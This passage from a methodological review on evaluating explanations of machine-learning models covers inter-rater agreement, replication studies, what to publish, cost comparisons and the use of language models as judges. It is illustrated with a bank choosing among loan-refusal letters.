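Experts gave the lowest average ratings on every criterion, both for this network and for one that classifies images. But only nine people rated each network, so one harsh expert could account for much of the gap. The study had 15 raters in all, so at least three rated both networks, and the two results are not fully independent.

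For the face network, two judges gave the same score 32% of the time and were within one point of each other 78% of the time. The other statistics were close to zero, with an ICC of 0.07 for a single judge, an alpha of 0.02 and a Fleiss' kappa of −0.02. Chouman and colleagues argue that these low values reflect the experts' stricter standards rather than random disagreement, and that the 78% shows strong practical agreement.

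Judges could agree to within one point 78% of the time by scoring at random. Suppose each judge independently gives a 5 35% of the time, a 4 40% of the time, a 3 20% of the time and a 2 5% of the time. The average score is 4.05, close to the study's 4.01. Two such judges will give the same score 32.5% of the time and come within one point of each other 78.5% of the time. When most scores are 4 or 5, agreement to within one point is very weak evidence that the scores reflect any judgement.

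The experts' strictness doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. Judges differed by one point about 46% of the time and by at least two points about 22% of the time, so the average squared difference was at least 0.46 + 4 × 0.22, or about 1.3. Experts scored 0.41 below beginners on average, and a constant gap of that size adds only 0.41², or about 0.17, to the average squared difference. The paper could have tested its explanation directly by reporting the consistency version of the ICC or the agreement within each group, but it reports neither.

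The ICC may instead be low because all the answers came from one system and were about equally good, which leaves judges few real differences to agree on. If so, the overall average of 4.01 could still be a fair summary of their opinions, but the scores can't show which answers were better. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 for individual answers would require about 57 such judges.

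### Different readers or noise?

The gap between experts and beginners could still be real. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), by Ehsan and Riedl, describes a case study in which people's professional and educational backgrounds seemed to affect how they perceived explanations. The differences were in confidence and understandability, and were most noticeable between people with and without technical knowledge of computing. The paper treats this as a hint from qualitative data and proposes proper comparisons, for example between the engineers and the passengers of self-driving cars.

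Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as knowledge of AI. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, gave 96 people explanations of how a model classified handwritten digits. Some digits were familiar and others came from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Familiarity with the digits affected how long people spent on the explanations and how correct and helpful they judged them to be.

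Groups may use the same explanation for different purposes. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), people without specialist knowledge treated explanations as a source of information about the subject, though mostly an insufficient one. Experts compared the explanations with what they already knew and criticised the model where it didn't fit real life. An expert who gives a 3 for usefulness may therefore be judging the model, while a beginner who gives a 4 may be grateful for any information.

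Not every study finds such an effect. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) selected 26 people with varied experience of machine learning and found no significant effect of background. With so few people, the study could easily have missed one.

To separate a real difference between groups from noise, the evaluator needs several judges in each group and should compare agreement within groups with agreement between them. If analysts agree with each other and applicants do too, but the two groups disagree, the groups probably want different things. If analysts disagree with each other as much as they do with applicants, there is little reason to interpret the difference between the groups.

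Averaging over groups is an error when they prefer different explanations, as in this invented example.

| | Applicants | Analysts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Points table | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The bank should send applicants the counterfactual and give analysts the points table, but from the averages it would conclude that it doesn't matter which explanation it uses.

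An average can also mislead when the mix of raters differs between explanations. Suppose applicants give every letter a 4 and analysts give every letter a 3. If eight applicants and two analysts rate one letter, it averages 3.8. If two applicants and eight analysts rate another, it averages 3.2, although each group rates the two letters equally. If one group is merely stricter and everyone rates every explanation, averaging does little harm to the ranking.

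When judges disagree about correctness, the evaluator should check the statements instead of averaging the scores, for example when beginners give 4.29 and experts 3.63 to the same statements. In Chouman and colleagues' automatic check, the figures quoted in the system's answers matched its stored data more than 94% of the time, so the experts' stricter ratings were not necessarily more accurate. The experts may have objected to something the check didn't cover, such as how the answers interpreted the figures.

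### What happened when researchers tried to repeat studies

Most of the evidence on whether a new team gets the same result when it repeats a study comes from a related field, the evaluation of computer-generated text. In the ReproHum project, laboratories in many countries set out to repeat studies in which people judged such text. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* how hard it was to find studies they could repeat.

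One study found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 in two leading publications on language processing. It kept 116 after dropping papers that contained no suitable experiment, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have required paying judges more than about $2,000. Fewer than 5% of the 116 could be repeated from public information alone. In 59 papers the number of participants was unclear, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were.

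The team then wrote to the authors and got replies for 39% of the papers. Many of those who replied couldn't help, most often because they had been graduate students at the time and nobody had kept the files. Others worked for companies that would not release the material. After several rounds of questions, the team had all the details it needed for 15 papers, or 13%. The team had already left out the most expensive studies and those that needed specialists, so the share of all human evaluations that someone could repeat in practice may be even lower.

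The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Across these experiments, the flaws included:

- wrong figures in the published paper, which made systems look better or worse than they were
- a failed attempt to show items in random order
- attention checks that the researchers applied to only some participants
- a method of combining scores that picked a preferred participant instead of taking an average.

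None of these would necessarily have lowered agreement between the judges, so a reader who saw only a good kappa would have had no warning. Belz and colleagues gave up their original plan and decided to standardise and correct each experiment first, then have two laboratories run it and compare their results with each other.

### Repeating a number, a ranking or a conclusion

*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) distinguishes between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. A repeated study can succeed at one and fail at another. For the bank, the value might be a letter's average score of 4.2, the finding that it scored higher than another letter, and the conclusion that including a target helps applicants understand letters.

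In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report one repeat study that preserved the original ranking and another that did not. In the first, judges rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from three sources. The average ratings were 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 out of 5 in the original study and 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14 in the repeat. All three fell, by 0.57 to 0.94 points, but their order stayed the same. In the second, two judges looked for factual errors in scientific definitions written by three systems. Both judges found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions in the original study, but in 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat, so the large differences between systems disappeared.

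The report pools 26 such sets of studies from 2023 to 2025. For each set, it measures the spread of the original and repeated scores around their average, as a percentage of that average. A spread of up to about 10% counts as good, up to about 30% as medium, and anything higher as poor. About 8 of the 26 sets were good, 13 medium and 5 poor. In one of the good sets, people ranked simplified medical letters by how easy they were to understand. The spread was 5.95%, with 98 judges in the original study and 40 in the repeat.

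Studies with seven or more judges usually had more repeatable results than those with fewer. So did studies with three or fewer answer options, and those in which judges compared texts instead of scoring each on its own. The advantage of larger panels fits the Spearman-Brown formula, but 26 cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. For instance, the comparison studies with the most repeatable results often had large panels too.

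### Repeats of studies on explanations

In one of the repeated studies, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) trained models to explain verdicts on whether a news claim was true. Three judges ranked explanations from two models and one written by a person for coverage, meaning that the explanation left out nothing important. Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated this in *ReproHum #0087-01* with three doctoral students and 40 claims. A lower average rank is better.

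| | Written by a person | Model trained on both tasks | Model trained only to explain | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Repeat | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 | 0.35 |

Alpha was low in both the original study and the repeat, and one of the three students preferred a model's explanations to the human ones. The overall order still stayed the same, because averages over 40 claims are steadier than any single ranking. A comparison between methods can therefore be useful despite low agreement on individual items, as long as there are enough items. The repeat covered only one of the original study's criteria.

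How repeatable this study appears depends on how the variation is calculated. Loakman and Lin put the variation between the original and their repeat at about 7% to 9%, which would count as good. The 2025 summary gives 18.49 for two studies and 28.16 once it includes another repeat, which is medium. Most of the increase from Loakman and Lin's figure to 18.49 seems to come from numbering the ranks from 0 instead of 1. This lowers the average score, so the same difference between scores becomes a larger percentage of it.

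Other replications of explanation studies are scarce. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One speaker, Nava Tintarev, noted this scarcity and described a series of replications that she and her colleagues ran on systems that make recommendations to groups of people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues also repeated their own experiments with new participants. This reduces the risk that a result came from an unusual sample, but a team repeating its own experiment may make the same mistakes again.

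Explanation studies are probably no easier to repeat than studies of generated text. Their judges are often specialists, who are hard to find a second time. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), another ReproHum study, had to drop one of two language pairs because the team could not get skilled annotators for it. An explanation study also depends on a particular trained model. If the researchers lose that model, nobody can produce explanations for new cases or check the answer key.

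### What to publish

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists incomplete documentation among the obstacles to repeating evaluations, particularly those with human judges. *HEDS 3.0* (2024) is a datasheet, a standard form for recording the full details of an experiment with human judges. Researchers often believe they have given every detail when their descriptions are too vague to follow. Belz and colleagues (2023) suggest having someone outside the team fill in the form to see where they get stuck.

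Researchers designed the form for generated text, so a study of explanations needs some additions. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported that 160 publications proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations, many with overlapping names. He wants evaluators to state whether they are measuring understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. The seminar's report also recommends checking fidelity before running a user study, comparing what people think they understand with what they do understand, and analysing each comprehension question separately.

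A team that wants others to be able to check and repeat its study should publish:

- its definition of interpretability, the full rubric, and what each criterion is about (the explanation, the output or the model)
- every explanation that judges saw, with the input and the model's output, and the trained model itself where possible
- the instructions, training, practice items and screens, exactly as judges saw them
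- how many judges took part, how the team found and paid them, what expertise they had, who verified it, and any connection with the authors
- how many judges scored each item, how many items each judge scored, and the code that put them in random order
- the rules for excluding people, when the team set them, and how many people each rule removed from each group
- every individual score with the judge's group but not her name, from before and after any discussion, provided the judges consented to this
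- agreement for each criterion and each group, with the exact version of the statistic, its margin of error and the table of counts behind it
- all comprehension questions, the answer key and where it came from, with results for each question alongside people's confidence
- the results of any faithfulness checks and planted explanations
- the code that turned individual scores into the published figures
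- the cost and the time each judge spent
- a public archive for all of this that will still exist when the student who ran the study has left.

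## Costing the study and using language models as judges

Suppose the bank has drafted 20 versions of its refusal letter and wants the one that applicants understand best. Five credit analysts who spend six minutes on each letter need 10 hours in total. At £80 an hour, an assumed rate for specialists, they cost £800. Ten lay raters who spend three minutes applying a rubric to each letter also need 10 hours in total, but at £15.60 an hour they cost £156.

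A comprehension test costs more because someone who has read one letter already knows something about the model when she reads the next. The bank therefore needs a separate group for each letter, with about 350 people per group to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in correct answers to a single question. Comparing two letters takes 700 people, which at ten minutes each comes to about 117 hours and £1,820. Testing all 20 letters would take 7,000 people and £18,200. The 20 letters also make 190 pairs, so even if all the letters are equally clear, the bank should expect nine or ten pairs to differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

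A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score explanations in place of a human rater. At an assumed price of £5 per million tokens, scoring all 20 letters costs 10 pence if the judge reads and writes a total of 1,000 tokens per letter.

### Set-up costs and recurring costs

These figures leave out most of the work, which is writing the rubric or the questions, piloting them, finding the people and usually getting approval from an ethics committee. For this, the table includes an assumed 40 hours of a researcher's time at £40 an hour, or 80 hours for the comprehension test, which also needs an answer key. The language-model judge has to be checked against human ratings, so the table adds £312, the price of one such check in 2026.

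| Method | Set-up | Judging | First round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committee | £1,600 | £800 | £2,400 | £800 |
| Rubric raters | £1,600 | £156 | £1,756 | £156 |
| Comprehension test (two letters only) | £3,200 | £1,820 | £5,020 | £1,820 |
| Language-model judge | £1,912 | £0.10 | £1,912 | £0.10 |

The language-model judge costs slightly more than the lay raters in the first round and becomes cheaper only from the third. The bank would also have to pay people to rate some of the letters to check the judge, and with only 20 letters, it may as well have people rate them all. The judge saves money when there are hundreds of explanations or when the bank repeats the study every month.

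Wages and any recruitment website fees recur in every round. The rubric and the ethics approval can often be reused if the procedure stays the same, although a first approval may take weeks, and that delay can matter more than the money. The bank needs a new answer key each time it retrains its loan model, and a new check on the language-model judge each time it changes the judge, the prompt or the kind of letter.

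The cost estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Comparing two letters takes about 200 people and £520 if each person answers ten questions instead of one and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2. Better sampling can save even more. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used it to cut the number of ratings needed to evaluate descriptions of neurons by a factor of about 40.

### XAI-Arena: 138,016 ratings from one model

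Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, used a language model on a scale that few human studies could afford. They trained four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on artificial data and on three real datasets about tumours, house prices and customers who might leave a phone company. They then explained the models with five methods:

- SHAP and LIME, which give each input a weight for one prediction.
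- DiCE, which produces counterfactuals.
- Partial dependence plots, which show how predictions change as one input varies.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much worse the model gets.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated each explanation four times, as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. Each time it scored the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight criteria and justified each score in a sentence. This produced 17,252 sets of scores, or 138,016 ratings. The main results cover the 9,988 sets for explanations without pictures.

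| Criterion | What the judge had to assess | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clearly the explanation is presented | 5.70 |
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive it is | 5.03 |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 |
| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 |
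| Trust calibration | Whether it helps the reader trust the model neither too much nor too little | 3.77 |
| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | 3.03 |
| Actionability | How much it helps the reader take the right next step | 2.89 |

The gap between clarity and transparency makes sense, since a short list of weights is easy to read but shows little of the calculation. SHAP scored highest for transparency and faithfulness, DiCE for clarity and actionability, and permutation importance for simplicity and overall interpretability.

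The scores for transparency and faithfulness are harder to believe, because the judge never ran the models. Its prompt named the model type and explanation method. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of logistic regression 1.57 points higher for transparency than explanations of the neural network, and it rated SHAP 2.23 points higher for faithfulness than LIME. These gaps may reflect real differences in the explanations, but the judge could also have repeated what people generally write about these methods. Hiding the names would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

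Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the judge's faithfulness scores for SHAP and LIME with a direct test, in which they removed the supposedly most important inputs and measured how much the model's output changed. The correlation was −0.13, whereas a judge that recognised faithful explanations should have produced a positive one. The scores correlated more strongly, at 0.66 to 0.75, with how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input. But SHAP was generally more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could account for much of that result.

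About 95% of the main ratings also concern artificial data, whose inputs have no meaning outside the experiment. A human reader would probably find an explanation about monthly phone charges more intuitive than one about a meaningless variable. But the judge rated the artificial data slightly higher for simplicity, at 5.04 versus 4.83.

### A correlation of 0.693 from 32 averages

To check the judge, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues paid 48 people £6.50 each through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The task was estimated to take 25 minutes, so the pay was £15.60 an hour. Each person rated six explanations on all eight criteria, so a rating cost about 14 pence. At that price, 138,016 human ratings would have cost about £18,700.

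All six explanations concerned one phone customer. For the four without pictures, the researchers averaged the 48 people's scores on each of the eight criteria, which gave 32 averages. These had a rank correlation of 0.693 with GPT-5.4's scores, averaged over its four roles, which the researchers call strong alignment.

That correlation could be high even if the judge were useless for choosing between explanations. Suppose people and the judge both give their highest scores for clarity, their next highest for simplicity, and so on down to actionability, with no overlap in scores between criteria. But within each criterion, the judge ranks the four explanations in the opposite order to people. The correlation over all 32 pairs would still be 0.97, because most of the variation is between criteria. A bank choosing a letter needs to know whether the judge gets the order right within each criterion.

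The correlations within criteria were 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.63 for interpretability, 0.39 for clarity, 0.20 for trust calibration and −0.894 for actionability. Each was calculated from only four explanations, and a judge that ranked four explanations at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's order exactly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. The correlations don't establish that the judge can assess transparency or that it tends to reverse people's rankings on actionability.

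DiCE's high actionability score still deserves a follow-up because it is one of the study's main findings. In the published example prompt, one of DiCE's counterfactuals is that a customer would be likely to leave if she cancelled her phone service and her total charges rose from about 221 to 8,462. This change formally alters the prediction, but it is hard to see what the company should do about it. A language model that associates counterfactuals with actionability might score one like this highly anyway.

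Averaging also hides how far the 48 people disagreed with each other. The judge's scores typically differed from people's averages by 0.87 points, which is more than permutation importance's lead over the other methods on interpretability (0.31 to 0.75 points). The judge scored 0.26 points higher than people on average, so leniency explains only part of the difference between them.

The choice of judge can also matter. The researchers gave the same 9,988 prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 and concluded that the models showed broadly similar patterns. Ratings of transparency fit that conclusion, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 for each pair of models. But for overall interpretability, GPT-5.4 and Claude correlated at 0.67, GPT-5.4 and Mistral at 0.18, and Claude and Mistral at close to zero. A researcher who had started with Mistral could have reached quite different conclusions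 about which explanations are easy to understand.

### A model in the role of a lay reader

GPT-5.4 gave its lowest simplicity scores when playing the end user, 1.84 points lower than when playing a developer. The prompt for the end-user role begins "You are an end user with no technical background" and adds that this reader wants something clear and simple. The lower scores show that the model followed the instruction, but they are not evidence of what a person without technical training would understand.

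Despite the instruction, the model can still interpret a table of SHAP values, so its output is at best a guess about where a beginner would get stuck. The human check did not test those guesses, because it averaged the end user's scores with those of the other three roles before comparing them with people's scores. Even a perfect imitation would only reproduce lay people's ratings, and Hase and Bansal's experiment with students showed that such ratings may reveal little about understanding.

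An evaluator could give the model a comprehension test instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave one to 38 people and two older models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* The task was to predict which of two iris species a classifier would choose from a flower's measurements. People and models saw a LIME explanation, similar flowers with their predicted species, or no explanation. Each model answered every question 38 times, to match the number of people.

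People's accuracy differed significantly depending on whether they had an explanation (*p* = 0.002), but GPT-4o's did not. The task included the average measurements of each species, so a capable reader could work out many answers without an explanation. A newer model would probably do that more reliably, which would make it a worse substitute for a lay reader, because its score wouldn't measure what the letter teaches if it could pass the test without the letter.

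GPT-4o also rated LIME and the similar flowers significantly differently on all five statements about quality, while people's ratings showed no significant difference on any. This is partly because 38 answers from one model vary much less than answers from 38 people, so even a small preference can be statistically significant. Running a model many times shows how consistent it is, but doesn't add independent judges.

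Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can assess explanations on subjective measures but cannot yet replace human judges. Most of their participants were researchers or students, and 32 of the 38 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so they were not typical lay readers.

### PASTA: learning to predict people's ratings

When a general-purpose language model acts as a judge, only its prompt describes what people like. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, instead trained a scorer on human ratings. Their system, PASTA, covers two kinds of explanation for image classifiers: heatmaps that highlight parts of a picture, and lists of concepts such as "wheel" or "beak".

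The study used 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods. Twenty-four people rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six questions, including whether each explanation was easy to understand. Five people answered each question about each explanation. This gave 633,000 ratings, which would cost about £86,000 at XAI-Arena's rate of 14 pence per rating.

According to the appendices to the preprint of *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), the raters all lived in India and were between 19 and 37 years old. They had training in deep learning and explanation methods, and weekly meetings to clear up confusion. The appendices give each person's task as 147 explanations, but 633,000 ratings work out at about 4,400 explanations per person, so 147 may have been the size of one batch.

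The scorer uses an existing image-and-text model such as CLIP to turn a new explanation into a list of numbers, from which a small network predicts the rating people would give. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the scorer on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. The table gives the agreement with the most common human rating, as a weighted kappa.

| Question | Best-performing scorer | One human rater |
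|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent with how I would explain the prediction? | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can it be trusted overall? | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Could a large number of people understand it, whatever their background? | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because each rater's own score helped determine the most common rating. Even so, the scorer is far less accurate than its creators suggest when they write that it effectively mimics human preferences. Its kappa on the two questions about understanding is only about half as high as on the other two, although those are the questions for which an evaluator would most like to avoid paying human raters.

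The questions that the scorer predicts best mainly measure plausibility. In the preprint, human ratings correlated at no more than 0.11 with several automatic measures of faithfulness. This becomes a problem when developers use the scorer to improve explanations. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed a heatmap method to maximise the scorer's predicted rating. For one photograph, that rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32, while measured faithfulness fell by two-thirds, from 0.098 to 0.033. The new heatmap highlighted areas that had not mattered and left out others that had. In their other example, faithfulness hardly changed.

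They also used the scorer to pick the best of several existing heatmaps for each image, and average faithfulness rose slightly. Choosing among explanations from ordinary methods therefore seems less risky than generating explanations to suit the scorer, though Herman's warning about selecting whatever people like still applies.

### Scoring descriptions of network features

Researchers who study the features inside neural networks have more reason than a bank to use language models as judges, because one network can contain tens of thousands of features. The best of these evaluations do not rely only on the model's judgement.

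*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. To test a description such as "cats", a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature and some near misses, perhaps about dogs, that should not. The researchers then run the network on both sets of texts. If 90% of the cat texts activate the feature and 60% of the near misses leave it inactive, the description's score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 0.72.

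Here the language model writes the questions and the network supplies the answers. This can reveal that a description is too broad, such as "dogs" for a feature that responds only to dalmatians, but the score doesn't show whether a person would understand the description.

The connection between what activates a feature and its effect is a matter of judgement, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored it from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Liu and colleagues had also used DeepSeek to write the descriptions, and a model may favour its own work, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the scoring. Its pass-or-fail decisions matched DeepSeek's in 80.4% of cases. Two researchers who had not seen DeepSeek's scores also rated 40 features, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those scores. This comparison is better evidence than XAI-Arena's check because it compares the order of 40 items on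 one criterion. But both researchers had experience with this kind of feature, so it supports using the judge in place of a specialist rather than a beginner.

The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature to write, test and revise its descriptions. At £5 per million tokens, that is £3.79 a feature, or about £15,500 for the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues found in one layer of a small model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites the cost of language-model judges as a reason to use a simple numerical rule when classifying features in every layer. In its tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reliably reproduced the rule's decisions. However, the sample contained only features that passed all three parts of the rule or failed all three, which are easier for any judge than borderline cases.

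### Long texts, familiar names and lenient judges

A language-model judge can be consistent but biased. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews research on such judges and lists several biases that could affect how they judge the bank's letters.

- Position: the judge favours a letter because of its place in the list.
- Length: it gives a wordy letter a higher score than a short one with the same content.
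- Recognisable names: it scores an explanation differently when it can see who or what produced it.
- Majority opinion: it moves towards a view that the prompt describes as popular.
- Irrelevant details: it gives weight to things that have nothing to do with the criterion.

*LEXam* (2025), which used language models to mark answers to law exams, adds that judges may favour their own writing or that of related models. If one company's model drafts the letters, a different company's model should score them.

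Language model judges may also be too lenient. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three language models and a group of people assessed explanations of why software had failed. The models and the people largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful fix. The models passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, but the people were much stricter. The models also agreed with each other more than the people did, so an evaluator who saw only the models' near-unanimous verdicts might have assumed they were correct.

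Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were fairly consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other. Their raw agreement was sometimes high, but partly because they gave nearly everything the same label, which is the problem kappa corrects for. The judges were rating the safety of chatbots' answers, so the size of the effect may differ for explanations.

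The bank can test for most of these biases for a few pence. It can score each letter several times, in a different order each time, then add three sentences of polite filler and score it again. If the filler raises the score for clarity, the judge is rewarding length. The bank can also include planted letters. A judge that has the points table and still gives a false letter full marks for transparency is unfit to score that criterion.

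### Comparing the four methods

The costs in this table are for the bank's 20 letters, under the assumptions above.

| Method | Cost | Subjectivity | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committee | £2,400, then £800 a round | High. Scores are informed opinions and depend on who the experts are. | Often low, because there are few judges and the same experts may not be available again. |
| Rubric raters | £1,756, then £156 a round | Moderate. Written descriptions limit what a score can mean, but raters still interpret them. | Moderate. Another team can reuse the rubric and recruit similar people. |
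| Comprehension test | £5,020 for two letters, then £1,820 a round | Low in scoring, because there is an answer key. Choosing the questions takes judgement. | Good if the team publishes the questions, the key and the loan model. |
| Language-model judge | £1,912, then 10 pence a round | High but easy to overlook. Scores depend on the model, the prompt and the role it plays. | High with a stored model and the same prompt, though answers can still vary. Often low with a different model. |

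The main attraction of a language-model judge is that its ratings can be reproduced, but only while the model remains available. If a company withdraws a model it offers online, nobody can repeat the ratings. A bank that expects to use the same judge for years should choose a model it can download and store.

### Screen by model, rate by people, test the finalists

The methods work best in stages, with the cheapest first. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues similarly recommend that language models screen many explanations and people examine the ones that matter. If the bank had 200 versions of its letter instead of 20, having the analysts and lay raters score them all would cost £9,560.

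1. **Screen by model.** An ordinary program first rejects any letter whose numbers contradict the points table. Two language models from different companies then score the rest, without seeing which method or model produced each letter. The bank keeps the 15 best and adds five that it picks at random from the letters the judges rejected. The scoring costs about £2.
2. **Rate by people.** Ten lay raters score these 20 letters for ease of understanding, and five analysts score them for transparency with the points table in front of them. Nobody knows which five the judges rejected. This costs £956.
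3. **Test the finalists.** The bank picks two letters that reach its minimum on both criteria and tests them on 700 people, for £1,820. A third group of 350 that sees only the decision would add £910 and show how much either letter teaches.

The five rejected letters test the screen. If one of them is among the raters' favourites, the judges have probably rejected other good letters too, and the bank should have people rate a larger sample. The bank should also compare the judges' ranking of the 20 letters with the raters' ranking on each criterion before it uses the same judges again.

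With only 20 letters, the bank should skip the screen. Halving the number that people rate would save £478, about a quarter of the cost of setting up the judge.
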